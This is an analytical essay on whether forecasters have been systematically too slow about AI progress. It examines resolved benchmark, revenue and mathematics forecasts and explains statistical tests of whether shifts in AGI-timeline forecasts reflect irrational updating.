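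Evidence from several separate periods helps. Forecasters who learn from one year's surprise should not keep being surprised in the same direction, so five years in a row of faster progress than forecast are much stronger evidence that forecasts run too late than fifty benchmarks that beat forecasts in one year. Within a year, the analyst can group related questions into clusters and calculate the margin of error from the clusters, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of language models. If the questions in a cluster always move together, the whole cluster counts as one observation.

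### Which questions, and compared with what

People remember surprising questions and write about them, so a list of examples from memory can make any community look biased. The choice of questions changes the result even when nobody is trying to mislead. One analysis gave the Metaculus community a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, little better than always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that this covered only a small subset of the questions, and that the full set scored 0.207. Paleka and colleagues note that news reports are an especially poor source of questions because they seldom mention events that didn't happen.

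The remedy is to set the rule for choosing questions before anyone knows the answers. The rule can be as simple as "every AI question on the site with a deadline before July". It should also specify which forecast counts. The July 2021 analysis used the forecast that stood a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, so that each question counted once and before its answer became obvious. Yearly surveys with a set list of questions meet this standard. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises the results of one such survey. In 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Someone who picked only one of those topics afterwards could have reported that the forecasts were about right, too low or too high.

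Even a well-chosen set of forecast errors needs to be compared with the errors of two simple baselines. "No change" predicts that today's value will persist, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 40 to 50 last year, and the community's median forecast for next year is 55. No change predicts 50 and trend extrapolation predicts 60. If the score reaches 61, the community expected too little progress and could have avoided most of that error by extrapolating the trend. A critic who predicted 60 may only have done the same extrapolation. If the score reaches 75, trend extrapolation was far off too, and a critic who predicted 75 probably knew something that past scores didn't show.

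The baselines are harder to beat than they look. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not beat either baseline, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well.

On yes-or-no questions about new developments, "no change" means answering that none will occur. On the 41 Metaculus questions, that would have given a Brier score of 0.268, worse than the community's 0.203. But answering 27% every time, which was the share of developments that did occur, would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew that share in advance, but it still suggests that the forecasters did little to distinguish likelier developments from less likely ones.

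### A checklist for "the community always gets this wrong"

- Did someone fix the list of questions before the answers were known, or did the critic assemble it afterwards?
- Could every question on the list have resolved either way by now? If it includes open-ended date questions, how does the number resolved compare with the sum of the probabilities?
- How many misses were there on the other side? If there were about as many, the forecasts are too narrow, not biased.
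- Does the bias appear in the quantity that matters for the date in dispute, or only in an average over benchmarks, revenue and publications?
- How many separate years or developments do the misses come from?
- Would no change or a continued trend have done better than the community?

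## What resolved questions about AI show

Since 2021, several groups of forecasters have answered fixed lists of questions about AI, and enough of those questions have resolved that we can check whether the forecasts tended to err in the same direction. Most forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue predicted slower growth than occurred, though the size of the error differed widely between groups. Forecasts of some other quantities, such as public concern about AI, predicted faster growth than occurred.

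### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest from the forecasting company Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress was slightly faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark, and slower than forecast on resistance to adversarial images, which are altered to fool a classifier.

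Four questions in a single year can't establish much. The largest miss, on the MATH benchmark, would have been far smaller if the deadline had been a month earlier, because Google's researchers published Minerva, the model that set the record, in the last days of June 2022.

A year later, in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The Metaculus community did best and was well calibrated. AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came next, with good medians but distributions that were probably too narrow. The tournament's superforecasters had probably expected too little progress, and Hypermind's forecasters did worst. So even on benchmarks in a year of fast progress, one community's forecasts were about right.

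The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, whose questions Open Philanthropy commissioned, covered more kinds of quantities. Benchmark scores rose faster than its forecasters expected, while computing power and publication counts grew more slowly than they expected. Since the forecasters overestimated both hardware and research, a shortage of either in their forecasts doesn't explain their error on benchmarks. More likely, they underestimated how much AI developers would get out of a given amount of each.

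### Experts and superforecasters on two technologies

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Its organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could persuade each other, and whether short-run accuracy correlated with particular long-run views (so far it has not). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers reported on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then, which concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

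AI did better than either group expected on all four headline AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
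| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a group's forecasts of scores are calibrated, these probabilities average 50% in the long run. On the three benchmarks alone, the superforecasters averaged 12% and the experts 30%. If the three questions were independent, calibrated forecasts would average 12% or less under 1% of the time, and 30% or less about 12% of the time. The evidence that the superforecasters were too slow is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the experts were. But it is weaker than the 1% figure suggests, because all three benchmarks test language models and their scores tend to rise together.

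People quote the Olympiad result most, but it comes from a date question that resolved early. Other date questions in the tournament, such as when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear, remain open. A probability of 2.3% is still a bad miss, but it should carry less weight than a score from a question with a fixed date.

Despite the difference on AI, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that they beat a "no change" forecast, and they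 did not beat trend extrapolation.

The experts' lead did not extend beyond AI, partly because experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among domain experts. These were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, 0.01 million tonnes.

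The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, but both groups expected more of the technology in their own field than superforecasters did. Their forecasts were closer to the truth than the superforecasters' on AI but further from it on climate technology. The AI experts' better record is therefore not clear proof of insight, since general optimism about one's own field would also have produced it.

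### A bullish crowd in 2025

AI Digest, a website that tracks AI progress, recruited 421 people for its 2025 survey, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their forecasts therefore show how well a group with short timelines did, but are weak evidence about AI researchers or the public.

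Respondents answered around the turn of the year and forecast values for the end of 2025. The last column shows the actual rise divided by the rise the median respondent expected.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
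| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The forecasts did well on benchmarks. Two were almost exact, two were too slow and one was too fast. Some of the outcomes are uncertain, however. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that newer, untested models might have scored higher. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, which turned a fairly close forecast into a moderately slow one.

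The median forecast for FrontierMath was also close largely because of when people answered. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open. Of the 413 forecasters whom AI Digest ranked, the AI Futures Project counts 138 who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The best score had been 2%, and o3 reached 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had therefore exceeded, within weeks, what the median early respondent expected by the end of 2025. The combined median looks accurate because two-thirds of the respondents answered after o3's result was public.

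Respondents' written reasons help explain the misses on the other benchmarks. On Cybench, many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a strong result would suggest a model could carry out cyberattacks. Others said the benchmark looked hard, and they did not extrapolate the trend in its scores. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train specifically for the test and scores to approach the ceiling quickly. These arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI is puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%, given that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

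The revenue forecast was the clearest error, but an outdated baseline accounts for part of it. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts combined revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. That correction closes roughly 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap exists because respondents underestimated growth, as revenue rose 4.8 times in a year. Even people who expected AI to transform the economy within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

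The same respondents greatly overestimated how fast public concern would grow. The median respondent expected the share of Americans who called computers or technology the country's most important problem to more than quadruple, but it barely moved. Some expected job losses and worries about safety to push the share up sharply. Epoch AI suggests that effects outside the laboratory are hard to forecast because forecasters lack good data to extrapolate.

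Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the forecasts were calibrated and the ratings independent, that would happen 12% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that respondents expected progress to be slower than it was. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody can score that forecast.

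### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

LEAP's panellists began forecasting in the summer of 2025, and AI passed several of their end-of-2026 forecasts months early. Besides the time-horizon forecast described earlier, Todd compares other LEAP forecasts with outcomes up to October 2026. Most panellists expected the best FrontierMath score to be less than 32% by the end of 2026, but it was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the average forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public for the end of 2026 were all well below 23%. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

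Forecasts of how much people would use and pay for AI were also too low, though the miss on use was smaller. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. The panel has done well so far on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

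Two features of the comparison bias it towards "too slow". Todd selected the questions from a much longer list. Also, in October, a forecast of the best score by the end of December could already have proved too low but not too high, because the score could still rise. Counting only the forecasts that had already been exceeded would make even a calibrated panel look slow, just as early date questions do. This can't explain a score of 94% where most people expected less than 32%, but it could explain many narrow misses, and those can't be counted fairly until the whole list resolves.

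Todd also ranks the groups, placing superforecasters and the public furthest behind, AI experts closer, and company leaders slightly too optimistic. The 2022 tournament supports ranking experts above superforecasters, but more recent forecasts do not. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster expected a time horizon of 3.5 hours at the end of the year, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Anyone who still corrects superforecasters' AI forecasts more heavily than experts' is relying on their record from 2022.

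### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest miss, measured in years, concerns unsolved problems in mathematics. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve them within a year if it chose to. One task was for an AI system to take a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems in 2000. The researchers' combined forecast gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible within 27 years, by about 2050.

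The survey's organisers repeated it in December 2024, and they have kept the questions almost identical from year to year, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Todd puts the new median for this task, from over 1,000 researchers, at about 2054. The date had moved a few years later while the systems were improving.

AI solved the first such problem less than two years later. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution that month to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the company's Claude model in about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the community that maintains the checking software confirmed it.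 DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) adds that a month earlier Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, had estimated that people and AI would together prove the hypothesis around 2050.

A strict judge might say that AI hasn't yet fully met the survey's wording, "without more input from humans." Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. But the researchers were not forecasting that AI would solve such problems with some human guidance in 2026 and then need another 28 years to solve them without it, so the wording can explain at most a small part of the miss.

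How the organisers asked the question matters more. They gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the two versions put the 50% point 34 and 17 years away, and the combined forecast put it about 24 years away. If the mathematics question had the same spread, the version with earlier forecasts would have given about 2042, which is still some 16 years late. Each task also went to only about 250 of the survey's 2,778 respondents, and 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

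A forecast with a 50% point 29 years away and a constant yearly chance implies about a 5% chance that AI would solve the task in the first two years. That is a large miss for one question. But the researchers gave forecasts for 39 tasks, and if each had a 5% chance of being solved this early, about two would be, even if the forecasts were perfect. People picked out the mathematics task after AI had solved it, so a fair test would cover all 39.

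Other groups came closer, partly because they answered easier questions. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that implies roughly 7% by November 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving about 81% and another quarter about 30%. The more confident quarter forecast better, but a single event is weak evidence that they understood the matter better.

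Metaculus forecasters were also less far off. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, with a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The question requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so it could resolve well after the proof is found. On a related question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 223 forecasters gave a 40% chance in December 2024, when AI researchers thought AI was a generation away from solving one.

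### The direction of error, by group and quantity

| Forecasters | Capabilities | Revenue and use | Other quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Too slow on three benchmarks of four | – | – |
| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | Too slow on benchmarks | – | Too fast on computing power and publications |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Much too slow | – | Too fast on climate technology |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Too slow | – | Too fast on climate technology, by more |
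| AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 | Much too slow on open mathematics problems | – | – |
| AI Digest respondents, 2025 | Two near hits, two too slow, one too fast | Too slow | Too fast on public concern |
| LEAP panel, 2025 and 2026 | Too slow | Too slow | About right so far on output and employment |

The forecasts in the capabilities column were mostly "too slow", across different organisers, participants and years. But the rows overlap, because most of them reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and several groups forecast the same tests. They probably amount to a few separate surprises: the jump on MATH in 2022, the scores of OpenAI's o3 at the end of 2024, and the mathematics results of 2026.

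In the July 2021 analysis described above, Metaculus's numeric forecasts on AI showed no bias in either direction, and its date and yes-or-no forecasts, if anything, overestimated the pace of progress. The tendency to underestimate it appeared later, when progress sped up, so it is not a permanent trait of forecasting communities. It would shrink or reverse if progress slowed while forecasters kept extrapolating from the fast years.

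The bias also shrinks when forecasters follow the field closely and have just seen a surprise. Metaculus was well calibrated on MATH and MMLU in 2023, a year after forecasts in the first contest were badly wrong, and most of AI Digest's respondents had seen o3 before they answered. Adjusting a general panel's capability forecasts towards faster progress is reasonable, especially if the panel answered before a recent jump, but the same correction could overshoot for a specialist group that has already accounted for the jump.

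Revenue forecasts have missed in the same direction, but the evidence covers only two years and a handful of companies. Forecasts of social effects show no consistent error to correct for. Forecasters overestimated public concern, slightly underestimated the use of AI at work, and were about right on changes in output and employment.

The results also don't support a general rule that people underestimate new technology. In the same tournament, some experts underestimated progress in AI while others overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture. A critic who relies on such a rule needs to explain why the disputed milestone resembles benchmark scores more than hydrogen or carbon capture. AGI as LEAP defines it only partly resembles benchmark scores, because the definition combines ability, which forecasters have underestimated, with a limit on cost and a product on sale.

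## When a drifting forecast is evidence of error

Because no AGI question has resolved yet, critics also look for mistakes in how the forecasts change. If a community's date keeps moving in one direction, they argue, its members should have expected the next move and made it already. Investors reason the same way about share prices. Anyone who knew that a price would be higher next week would buy today, which would raise the price immediately.

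Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, made this argument about Metaculus in April 2022, after its forecast date for weakly general AI had moved about five years closer. He complained of people who update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" six years after a better reasoner has done so, and contrasted them with a sane person whose beliefs follow a "random epistemic walk". *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a forum post that criticises Yudkowsky, quotes the remark.

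By 12 May the forecast date had moved again by about as much. DeepMind had just presented Gato, a single neural network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't update off this." Another commenter agreed that the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

One forecaster on the question gave a different explanation. They had doubted that any laboratory would bother to build a single system for the question's odd mix of language tasks and a video game. Gato removed that doubt, and they moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026.

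A move that large can be rational. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that laboratories will take an interest in such combined systems. If they do, the forecaster expects success by 2034 at the latest, with a 50% chance by 2026. If they don't, the forecaster expects it to take until the 2040s. The overall median is therefore 2034. When a laboratory publishes a combined system, the forecaster rules out the later dates and the median drops to 2026, although their view of how fast AI is improving hasn't changed. Some members of a forecasting community may have moved for this reason and others because they had underestimated AI, and the two groups can't be told apart from the median alone.

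### Why a rational probability can drift

Yudkowsky's argument draws on the martingale property, the rule that a rational probability today equals the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. Someone who expects that average to be higher than their current probability should raise it now. But Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that the rule constrains only the average. The most likely direction of change can be predictable, as long as the rarer moves in the other direction are larger.

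Lewis uses the example of the 2022 French presidential election, for which Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election in January. A forecaster who agrees should expect the next piece of news to favour Macron, because the evidence so far mostly has. Suppose good news for Macron would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. The average stays at 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad, so the forecaster expects the forecast to rise two times out of three. Several rises in a row would be unremarkable. In general, forecasts above 50% tend to drift up and forecasts below 50% tend to drift down, because the likelier outcome happens more often.

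Questions with a deadline drift even more regularly. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives the example of someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and asks for the probability of at least one zero. The correct forecast starts at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after the first roll, 57% after the second, and so on down to 10% after the ninth and 0% after the tenth. The martingale property holds every day. On the first day, for example, the forecast has a 10% chance of rising to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to 61%, which average to 65%. Yet until a zero comes up, the forecast is nine times as likely to fall as to rise each day, and about 35% of the time it falls on all ten days.

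A question such as "Will AI do this before 2030?" is like the die if the event could happen at any time. A good forecaster would steadily lower its probability as time passes without the event happening.

The martingale property limits how far forecasters should expect their forecasts to move. Joe Carlsmith, writing about the risk of catastrophe from AI, explains that people should see at most a 1-in-x chance that their probability will later grow x-fold. For example, someone who gives an event a 5% chance should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 50%. Carlsmith adds that people who think an event unlikely should usually expect to find it less likely as evidence comes in, so a steady rise is a warning sign.

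The warning has exceptions. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying starts at 8%, and they should expect it to rise to 10% because the sign probably won't appear, even though they will probably survive. But the rise is only two points, so a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% on seeing no sign made a mistake either before or after the jump.

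A drifting forecast is still some evidence of slow updating, since slow updaters' forecasts drift more often than good updaters' do. One forum commenter guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was twice as likely if its members updated slowly as if they updated well, but called that guess made up. A reader who started at even odds and accepted the guess would end up 67% confident that the members updated slowly.

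### Why dates drift more than probabilities

The martingale property holds for probabilities and averages, but not necessarily for medians, and the headline figure in a timeline forecast is a median. If a milestone has a constant hazard and a median five years away, there is an 87% chance that it won't arrive in the next year. If it doesn't, and forecasters learn nothing else, the median will again be five years away, so the published date will move a year later. A rational forecaster therefore expects the date to recede by a year in most years, and can't prevent this by adjusting the forecast now.

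With the same hazard, the average arrival date is about 7.2 years away. It also moves a year later after an uneventful year, but there is a 13% chance that the milestone arrives during the year and the date moves up to that moment. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average out to today's figure, whereas the same calculation for the median gives a date about three and a half months later.

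A rational forecaster's date can also drift earlier. Lewis notes that when a distribution has a long tail, new evidence will usually pull its average towards the most likely outcome and occasionally move it far into the tail. AGI forecasts have this shape. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that current methods will lead to AGI, with an average date of 2035, and otherwise expects it around 2085. The overall average is 2050. If evidence accumulates gradually, there is a 70% chance that the average will creep 15 years earlier, to 2035, which would look like slow learning, and a 30% chance that it will move 35 years later, to 2085.

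*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that movement in a forecaster's expected date, however large, is not enough by itself to show irrationality. For any path the expected date takes, some pattern of incoming evidence would make that path very likely. A critic also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. A ten-year move is enormous for someone who was sure of the date to within two years, but ordinary for someone whose range covered a century.

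Converting the date into a probability avoids this problem. If the community publishes its whole distribution, an analyst can track from day to day the probability of AGI before 2030, which does have to obey the martingale property.

### How much a probability should move

Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Their central result is that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

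To prove this, let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, so that the average of q is p. Then the average of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), is also the average of q² minus p², because the terms p and q cancel on average.

Once a question resolves, no uncertainty is left, so the expected total movement is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a question that starts at 20%, this is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecast that climbs from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 has four steps that each contribute 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.16. This is exactly the expected amount, so by this measure the steady climb is ordinary, even though it looks like slow learning. A forecast that sits at 0.2 and then jumps to 1 has a movement of 0.64, four times as much.

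The jump isn't irrational either. If all the news comes at once, a forecast of 0.2 goes to 1 a fifth of the time and to 0 the rest of the time. The fall to 0 is a movement of only 0.04, but the average over both outcomes is again 0.16. The falling forecast in the die example has a movement of only 0.05, against an expected 0.23, and it is correct every day. A single path of small steps can therefore never show that a forecaster updates too slowly, though a single path that swings enough can show that a forecaster updates too much. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin put the cutoff at a movement of 2.69, which would take about eight swings between 20% and 80%.

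The identity also implies that people who update in small steps must update often. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* includes the calculation for a belief that starts at 20% and changes by one percentage point at a time. On average, the belief needs 0.16 / 0.01² = 1,600 changes to reach certainty, and most of them cancel out.

The comparison becomes a real test when it covers many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which questions starting at 20% would reach after about 19 resolutions if they are reasonably independent. They applied the test to over 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Underreaction would have produced too little movement, so their typical fault was changing their minds too much. On Betfair,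 a large betting market, movement in sports prices closely matched the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed the high-frequency noise.

### Tests for slow updating

If a community takes several days to absorb news, a rise in its forecast one day should predict another rise the next. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by correlating each day's change in the community median with the previous day's. On most questions, a rise was usually followed by a fall. The post attributes this to noise, since a stray forecast moves the median and later forecasts move it back. The questions with the most forecasters did show a slight positive correlation, perhaps 0.1 judged by eye, but it disappeared over two days.

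This is reassuring about how Metaculus reacts to daily news, but it has little bearing on Yudkowsky's complaint, which was about a delay of years. A community could update promptly on each day's headlines and still misjudge for years what they imply about AGI. The sample also covered topics other than AI.

Lewis suggests a check that works over longer periods. If forecasters update too slowly, their first forecasts on each question may be well calibrated, while their later ones become more and more underconfident. The check requires many resolved questions with several forecasts on each.

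Economists have a more direct method, which Coibion and Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015. It asks whether forecasters' latest revisions predict their remaining errors:

outcome − current forecast = a + b × (current forecast − previous forecast) + noise

If b is zero, revisions are neither too small nor too large on average. If b is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so forecasters underreacted to the news. If b is negative, they overreacted.

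Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran this regression on 22 series of professional forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, unemployment and interest rates. For the consensus (average) forecast, b was positive in 17 of the series, but for individual forecasters it was negative in 14. For nominal GDP growth, the consensus had a b of 0.56, so when the consensus rose by one point, growth came in 0.56 points above the new forecast on average. For individuals, b was −0.22, so a forecaster who raised their forecast by one point had typically raised it 0.22 points too much.

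A group can underreact even when its members overreact, because each member has seen only part of the news. Suppose everyone expects a benchmark score of 50, and two independent pieces of news each raise or lower the true value by 4 points. Two forecasters each learn a different piece, and both pieces are good. Each should forecast 54, since the piece they haven't seen is, as far as they know, as likely to be bad as good. Instead, each overreacts by half, about the amount that Bordalo and colleagues estimate, and forecasts 56.

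| News | Forecasts | Consensus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 56 and 56 | 56 | 58 |
| One good, one bad | 56 and 44 | 50 | 50 |
| Both bad | 44 and 44 | 44 | 42 |

A forecaster who hears good news overreacts, saying 56 when the outcome averages 54, halfway between 58 and 50. But whenever the consensus moves, it moves two points too little. Each forecaster responds too strongly to one piece of news and not at all to the other.

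A consensus that underreacts to news therefore does not prove that its members underreact, and telling them to react more strongly would make their individual forecasts worse. The result also depends on members having different news. If both forecasters in the example had heard the same good news and nobody knew the other piece, both would forecast 56, making the consensus 56, while the outcome would average 54. The consensus would then overreact just as its members do. AI forecasters share much of their evidence, so the economists' finding about consensus forecasts may not apply to them.

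Nobody can run the regression on AGI dates, because it needs outcomes. It would work on benchmark scores or revenue if a community forecasts the same quantity at least twice before the question resolves. A positive b on those questions would be good evidence that the community underreacts to AI news, and would support moving its AGI date further in the direction of its latest revision.

### The history of Metaculus's AGI dates

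Most of the dates up to 2023 in the table come from The Decoder. Two of the later ones come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| Spring 2022, roughly | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| July 2022 | – | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 |
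| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between 2020 and 2023, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 24 years closer, the kind of drift Yudkowsky objected to. Newcomers may explain part of it, as the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747. The forecast date for general AI moved about two decades closer in a few months of 2022, then seven years further away between July and September. A community that was merely slow to accept one piece of good news would not have reversed like that.

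Extending the forecast's trend would not have corrected it either. One analyst fitted a line to Metaculus predictions made from 2022 onwards and found that the predicted date of AGI was coming closer by 16 years per year. The line implied that AGI would arrive on 31 October 2023.

The community may have moved its forecast for weakly general AI too far, since its 2023 median of January 2026 proved too early. Suppose that in early 2022 it gave a 10% chance of arrival by that date. Under Carlsmith's limit, that probability had at most a one in five chance of rising to 50%. The forecast then fell to zero, for a total movement of 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, against an expected 0.09. Forecasters who ignored the news of 2022 and 2023 would have scored better on this deadline than those who followed it. But this is only one deadline, on an oddly specified question.

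During 2025 the forecast date for general AI moved two years and four months later. Wiblin attributes the change in mood to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their training in mathematics and coding had not carried over to messier tasks such as booking a flight, and much of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, which was too expensive to keep increasing. These are real reasons, but a constant hazard would have produced about a year of the delay without them.

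The mood reversed within months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin traces the reversal to December 2025, when programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete large projects alone. Wiblin also concludes that longer thinking time had contributed less to earlier progress than people believed. Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen at a roughly steady pace since September 2024, through both the gloom and the excitement. When a forecast date moves later and then earlier while measured ability rises steadily, forecasters seem more likely to be overreacting than updating too slowly, although one such swing could also be a reasonable response to mixed evidence.

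The small net change since early 2025 is misleading. In February 2025, the Metaculus distribution for general AI had its 25% point at October 2026, its median at April 2030 and its 75% point at April 2038. If members had learned nothing by October 2026 except that AGI had not arrived, they would have removed the first quarter of the distribution and scaled up the rest. The new median would have been the old 62.5% point, probably around 2033. The actual median in the second half of 2026 was November 2030, which is seven months later than the February 2025 median but two or three years earlier than the passage of time alone would imply. Entries that nobody updated might account for some of this difference, but the 25% point is now March 2028, so members seem to have removed most of the dates that have passed.

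The probability of AGI before a fixed date has been steadier than the median. In February 2025, the probability of AGI before April 2030 was 50%. In the second half of 2026 it was about 44%, interpolating between the quartiles. A change of six points in a year and a half is not evidence of irrationality in either direction.

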